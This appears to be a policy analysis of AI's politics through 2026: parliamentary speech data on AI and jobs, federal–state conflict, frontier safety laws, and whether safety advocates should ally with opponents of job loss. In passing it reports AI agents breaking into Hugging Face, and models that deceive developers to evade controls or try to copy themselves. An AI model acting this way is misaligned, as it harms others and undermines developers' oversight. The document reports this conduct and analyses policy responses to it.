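Legislators around the world have said little about compensating workers who lose jobs to AI. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and a language model identified 5,317 of these that linked AI to work. The model then recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what response the speaker proposed. Its relevance labels matched the lead human coder's 98 percent of the time.

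Support for adopting and investing in AI made up 55.2 percent of the proposed responses. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 percent and training 20.6 percent. Compensation, which included unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income, made up 2.3 percent.

| Party family | View of AI at work | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches that took a view | Regulation and restriction |
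| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulation and adoption |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Adoption and investment |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right | Opportunity in 80–86% | Adoption and investment |

The radical right's position is the most surprising, because its politicians talk about AI and national competitiveness rather than the threat to workers, even though voters exposed to earlier automation moved towards their parties. Their stance fits the earlier finding that nationalist voters hesitate to restrict an industry their own country leads. It also leaves workers who fear AI and dislike the left with few politicians to represent them on the issue.

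The most common subject among calls for regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, at 36.1 percent. Safeguards against displacement came second, at 27.2 percent, although they would cover much larger occupations. This supports Olson's argument, since writers, musicians and publishers have associations to represent them and existing rights to defend, and they have had more attention than clerks.

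Speeches linking AI to work were still rare, though they rose from about 0.2 percent of all speeches in 2023 to nearly 0.6 percent in early 2026. Speeches are also a poor guide to laws, because laws depend on coalitions, courts and lobbying, and because parties in government were more favourable to AI than those in opposition. Chueri and Törnberg warn that visible job losses could change this pattern quickly. Axios reports that Andy Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, expects a "real populist backlash" in the United States if unemployment moves by two percentage points and people blame AI.

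### The federal order against state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list those it considers too burdensome, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with laws on the list. A president can't cancel a state law by order, though Digital Planet writes that this order preempts state legislation. Only a court or Congress can override a state law, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

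The order has not stopped the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, later the same month, and Texas and dozens of towns have since moved against data centres. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI rules, and supporting such a law has become politically risky. Curi reports that Democratic groups ran advertisements against House Republicans over a 2025 vote that would have gutted state AI laws, and that Democrats unseated Republicans in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania after using AI policy against them.

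Even if the administration got the federal law it wants, many of the measures described here might survive. The order asked officials to draft a national standard that would leave states free to regulate data-centre infrastructure and their own use of AI. Those two areas cover the November ballot measures and nearly everything in the Tufts count. The laws on nursing and therapy rest on the states' long-standing power to license professions. A state rule that made private companies keep human clerks would have neither protection, so the federal government could attack it more easily.

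## Would rules born of a jobs backlash reduce the main risks of AI?

Rules that voters demand out of fear for their jobs could replace some lost income, but they would do little to reduce the main risks of AI, such as someone using it to make a biological weapon or companies losing control of their most capable models. Three American states have passed laws aimed at those dangers, and fear for jobs seems to have played little part in getting them passed.

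### Four risks and who stresses them

**Lost income and local decline.** Workers lose wages when AI takes over their jobs, and the places where they spent those wages decline. Unions and labour economists stress this most. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, is publishing a series of proposals with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, starting with stronger unemployment insurance. The second paper, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, argues that workers need more bargaining power as employers adopt AI.

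**Catastrophic misuse** means using AI to kill many people or do enormous damage, for example with a new pathogen or an attack on a power grid. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour.

**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop or correct it. AI safety researchers have long worried about this, and the worry spread after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two months later, groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible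 Innovation (ARI, 2026), does not mention jobs.

**Concentration of power** is the risk that a few companies, or a government, gain so much money, information or force from AI that nobody can hold them to account. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier safety law, said the public should be in charge of the future, "not a handful of AI giants", according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). McGuire also worries about the government, which can already buy phone locations, payment records and browsing histories without a warrant. AI makes it cheap to analyse this data for every citizen.

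Mass job loss could also hand power to the owners of AI, because people whose work nobody needs cannot put pressure on anyone by striking. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 essay, treats the gradual loss of human influence as an extension of job losses and concentrated power. But a remedy for one risk may do nothing about another. For example, a generous state income for people who lose their jobs would not make them safer from an engineered virus.

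### What each kind of rule would do

| Instrument | Lost income and local decline | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff disclosure | Better information, no direct help | No effect | No effect | Slight |
| Human-only job rules | Helps the occupations covered | Little effect | Helps only where the reserved decision is itself dangerous | Slight, by keeping some workers' power to strike |
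| Taxes and transfers | Helps most, if generous | No direct effect | No direct effect | Helps, especially with public ownership |
| Data-centre limits | No help for office workers; fewer construction jobs | Possible short delay | Possible short delay | Could favour firms that already own data centres |
| Frontier safety rules | No help | Direct but weak | Direct but weak | Some openness about the largest developers |

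A law that makes employers report AI layoffs gives governments information about AI's effect on jobs. In his May 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Andy Hall, the Stanford professor who co-wrote the study of House votes on trade, argues that governments need this information before they can respond well. He wants help for workers that starts automatically when unemployment rises by a set amount, which requires a trusted estimate of how much of the rise AI caused. Disclosure doesn't reduce the risks of misuse or loss of control, because a company can report every layoff accurately and still release a dangerous model. It could also punish honest employers, because if most leave the AI box blank, as they have in New York, the few that tick it will take all the blame.

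Human-only rules protect the wages of the workers they cover, but customers face higher prices or longer waits. The rules reduce the danger from AI only where the decision they reserve for humans is dangerous, such as firing a weapon. A law that protects a bookkeeping clerk's job gives the clerk no say in how OpenAI trains its next model. If such rules covered much of the workforce, they might preserve some of workers' bargaining power, but so far they have mainly protected occupations that were already organised.

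Taxes and transfers do the most to replace lost income because they can reach a clerk in any town, unionized or not. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax the technology industry to pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net, but these measures would not make AI models safer. His *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists endorsements from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and from Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

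Public stakes in AI companies, such as those Senator Sanders wants, would spread ownership more widely. They could also weaken regulation, since a government that pays benefits out of AI profits loses money when it blocks a release.

Data-centre limits are the only popular demand that could slow the development of dangerous models, because developers need enormous computing power for training. A ban in one Ohio town would probably just move a building, but a statewide ban in Texas would cause a longer delay. Suppose national capacity doubles every year and the Texas ban removes 41 percent of one year's additions, the state's estimated share for 2028. Capacity would end that year at 1.59 times its starting level instead of twice, and normal growth would close the gap in about four months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because builders could move some projects elsewhere and developers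 could use more of their existing computers for training and fewer for serving customers.

Limits on new data centres do not affect what anyone does with a finished model. They could also increase concentration, because a company with large data centres gains an advantage when its rivals cannot build. The national moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would last until Congress passes strong AI regulations, so it is partly a way to force other rules through. Its effect on catastrophic risk would depend on whether those rules dealt with safety or with wages and power bills.

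### What the frontier safety laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. California and Illinois also require a public report on each new model and protect employees who raise safety concerns.

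| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

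The California and Illinois laws define a catastrophic risk in the same way. A model must contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
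- escape the control of its developer or user

This definition closely matches the risks of misuse and loss of control, but the duties attached to it are light. The committee's analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" and notes that it sets no standard for a company's plan. The state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, so a company that promises little can comply easily. The largest fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and a smaller percentage for bigger companies.

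The threshold for reporting an incident is also high. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. A developer would probably not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, unless the agents' conduct met all the conditions of that exception.

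Legislators weakened California's bill to meet industry groups' objections. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that without audits, enforcement depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement but lost it in negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

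Illinois kept the audits. Law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), explains that the auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other and that payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own plan, but the company still decides how demanding that plan is.

These laws don't cover some dangerous developers. Business groups that opposed parts of SB 53 argued that a company with little revenue can build a risky model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their proposal would have extended the rules to more companies, though they wanted lighter penalties. The laws also do nothing for displaced workers. They could slightly increase displacement if they speed up adoption, as some workers in Germany and Spain may fear.

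SB 53 has one provision aimed at concentration of power. It calls for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give university researchers and others access to the hardware that large companies dominate. The Economic Security Project (2025), whose California affiliate co-sponsored the law, presents CalCompute as a public option for cloud computing. Planning begins only if legislators fund it.

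### Did fear for jobs help pass them?

Public statements by the laws' supporters suggest that jobs were at most a minor theme. In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen said SB 315 would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The Illinois Senate Democrats' statement, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, never mentions employment. Illinois legislators also cited the lack of federal action, according to Capitol News Illinois, and the state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5.

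The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act gave similar reasons. Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law* lists the main concerns in the memo that accompanied the bill: tests in which models tried to copy themselves or deceive people, help with designing biological weapons, warnings from AI companies, and slow federal regulation. When the governor signed the law, the sponsors mentioned "large-scale labour market impacts" only in a quotation from the International AI Safety Report that also listed hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

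California's governor brought up jobs as a reason to be proud of the industry. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), Google, Apple and Nvidia have created hundreds of thousands of them.

Some evidence points the other way. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the state branch of the Service Employees International Union and a council of iron workers all registered support for SB 53. The committee's analysis lists workforce displacement among the harms AI is already causing, and the law gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the body that plans CalCompute. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that unions and civil rights groups in New York saw the RAISE Act as protection against job displacement and discrimination. That report deserves little weight, because nothing in the Act's main requirements would protect jobs and no other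 outlet reports this motive.

Unions may have backed these laws because they distrust AI companies, or because they wanted allies for later fights. They have used other bills to protect jobs. Around Labor Day 2026, nearly a year after SB 53 became law, California unions were pressing Governor Newsom to sign a separate set of worker protections, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026).

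Support from part of the industry probably mattered more. Anthropic backed both SB 53 and SB 315. It told California legislators that SB 53 would write into law practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and would stop competition from eroding them. Few companies have a similar reason to support a law that stops them from replacing staff with AI.

### Should safety advocates side with opponents of job loss?

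The dispute goes back at least to 2022, when digital artists protested AI-generated images and some tried to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law. Some people who feared an AI catastrophe wanted to support them because they thought anything that slowed AI would give more time to make it safe.

Others in the same community objected that the artists' rules would slow the wrong things. AI development depends mainly on computing power, data and better algorithms. If a law blocks one, the others keep improving, and progress may jump when the law changes. Restricting data could also make AI harder to control. A model trained only on out-of-copyright work would learn mostly from people who wrote about a century ago, and safety researchers would struggle to get the modern data they need.

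The objectors also feared that a bad law would be hard to replace, and that the public would lose benefits such as nearly free entertainment made to each person's taste. But they conceded that if very powerful AI were less than about five years away, there might be no time for anything better than helping friendly groups pass badly designed rules.

Two later developments support the objectors. Members of parliament calling for AI regulation came to raise copyright more than any other subject, so the risk of badly aimed rules was real. And three states have since passed laws aimed directly at catastrophic risk without having to present them as job protection. The exception has also become more important, because AI has improved much faster than most people expected in 2022. Voters rewarded the 2018 to 2019 tariffs even though they did not bring jobs back, which is another reason to expect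 that a law could miss its target and still last.

The opposite argument, made in 2023, is that a moral backlash could slow dangerous development more than any law. If people came to see building advanced AI as shameful, researchers would leave the field, investors would pull out, and landlords, lawyers and suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies. Laid-off professionals would have the time, savings and skills to organise such a movement. Supporters point out that bans on chemical weapons and human cloning followed public revulsion. They think similar revulsion in both the United States and China might make an AI treaty possible.

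Little of this has happened. Public opinion of AI is poor, but companies are still hiring hundreds of thousands of people to build data centres. Stigma is also hard to target, and would fall on the researchers who test models for danger as well as those who make them more powerful, since many work for the same companies.

It can also encourage violence, which the argument's supporters reject. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted on a public forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack.

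Transformer's essay proposes a broad political movement built on people's existing worries, including jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. He sees job losses, surveillance and the danger to humanity as effects of the same cause, unaccountable companies.

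Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a movement would drop the issue of extinction when it came to writing laws. He thinks the safety community's main strengths are its expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both. Transformer replies that existential risk already came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll, so it may need a coalition to get any attention.

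In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe without making them worry less about present harms. Even so, the two concerns may compete for legislators' time.

Campaigning on job loss may also recruit fewer people than its supporters assume. In a trial with 3,467 British adults, the research group Social Change Lab measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100 on its scale, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. This fits the pattern in the United States, where voters have acted against data centres but done little about clerical jobs.

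Illinois is a small test of whether everyday concerns crowd out catastrophic ones. Capitol News Illinois reports that a rival bill, which Anthropic supported, combined frontier safety rules with protections for children who use chatbots. Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version of it before switching to SB 315, which stakeholders had negotiated. The final law covers catastrophic risk but leaves out the protections for children. Leicht fears the reverse, although this bill came from negotiations rather than a mass movement.

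Few organisations in the alliance formed so far have jobs as their main concern. In October 2026 a group of progressive organisations led by Guardrails Action warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that many unions see reasons to support the AI industry. The building trades, for example, gain from data centres. Safety advocates who want a partnership with organised labour would therefore first have to persuade unions that disagree among themselves.

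An alliance on jobs could also divide the parties. Hall finds that both parties support regulating AI when the questions are broad, but that Democrats favor economic intervention much more than Republicans do when the questions are more specific. In the states, Democratic bills on AI and work mostly restrict surveillance and automated decisions, while Republican bills mostly call for data collection and training plans. Frontier safety rules have so far passed with votes from both parties, which would be harder if they were in the same bill as a tax on automation.

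### When might the backlash come?

McGuire expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He cites studies finding that the capabilities of leading models double about every four months. At that rate, they would double eight times by the election, making the models roughly 250 times more capable than in spring 2026. He doesn't claim to know how that would affect employment, but he argues that even temporary job losses will anger people who do not care about national productivity.

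He wants Congress to act early on testing models for safety before release, limiting government surveillance, sharing AI's gains through income support and taxes, and keeping AI technology from China. If Congress delays, he expects a crisis to prompt a rushed law that would fail to protect Americans and badly damage the industry.

Hall thinks the real backlash has not started. He distinguishes anxiety, which is widespread, from concrete demands for punitive policies, which are rare.

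Hall admits that his trigger, a two-point rise in unemployment that people blame on AI, is arbitrary, but it has some basis in election results. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, and two points would have been enough to reverse the 2024 result. Those estimates come from ordinary recessions, when output falls along with jobs. AI companies describe a future in which the economy booms while people lose work, and Hall expects voters to be angry at being left out of the boom.

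Hall's threshold of a two-point rise in unemployment is high, equal to about 3.4 million people, or some 16 times the AI-related layoffs that Goldman Sachs has counted since May 2023. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5 percent, and only 6 percent by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. The rate was already a little above 4 percent in early 2026, so neither forecast implies a two-point rise. The unemployment rate also leaves out much of the harm from unfilled vacancies.

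But the political effect could spread well beyond those who lose work, as it did with Chinese imports. Hall cites research showing that voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing. For example, a nurse with a secure job may change her vote because her son can't find his first job.

Hall expects that once the backlash starts, people will demand bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent before their jobs are automated, much heavier taxes and perhaps the break-up of the largest AI companies. He worries that politicians will adopt whatever ideas are already circulating, including data-centre moratoria and taxes on computing power regardless of its use. Such a tax would apply at the same rate to a hospital's medical research as to a company's riskiest training run.

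Hall and McGuire disagree about what to do before then. McGuire wants Congress to pass income support and new taxes now. Hall thinks a settlement designed in advance, especially one designed by the AI companies, won't last, because people accept such bargains when they have fought for them. He would measure job losses carefully, study possible policies, and have the companies commit to share profits if unemployment reaches an agreed level.

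### What if the wrong danger becomes visible first?

Political pressure follows harm that people can see, and AI's harms will probably not all appear at once. In 2026 the danger from frontier models became visible first. After the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and warned that AI could escape human control. Industry leaders then called for a slower pace, and Newsom told California officials to draft new safety proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for frontier models, as Sacchi and Buzzelli describe. In 2024 he had vetoed a stronger bill than SB 53.

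*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were already preparing a safety bill when Coxon resigned. Trump rejected new guardrails, saying they would help China. Even so, a single attack and a resignation advanced frontier safety rules more in two months than years of worry about jobs had.

The order could easily reverse. If a recession leads firms to lay off staff whom AI has made unnecessary, as Goldman's economists expect, the layoffs would probably dominate the news for months. Legislators might then spend their time on consent rules and automation taxes while the most capable models kept improving under weak state laws. Taking up legislators' time is the simplest way for a jobs backlash to increase catastrophic risk, even if none of the new rules does harm.

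Waiting for visible harm also does more harm with some risks than with others. A government can start paying displaced workers a year late and still make up much of their loss, although the China shock shows that delay does lasting harm. But it can't reverse a pandemic. Acting early on thin evidence may waste effort, while waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act. The committee's analysis of SB 53 calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Hall's automatic triggers therefore suit income support much better than catastrophic risk, because a trigger based on a disaster would take effect only after the disaster.

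The public will learn little from incident reports, which are meant to reveal dangers before a catastrophe, much as layoff disclosure is meant to reveal job losses before a crisis. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its emergency office must send legislators a yearly summary that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. Illinois will publish its first summary in 2029, after the next presidential election.
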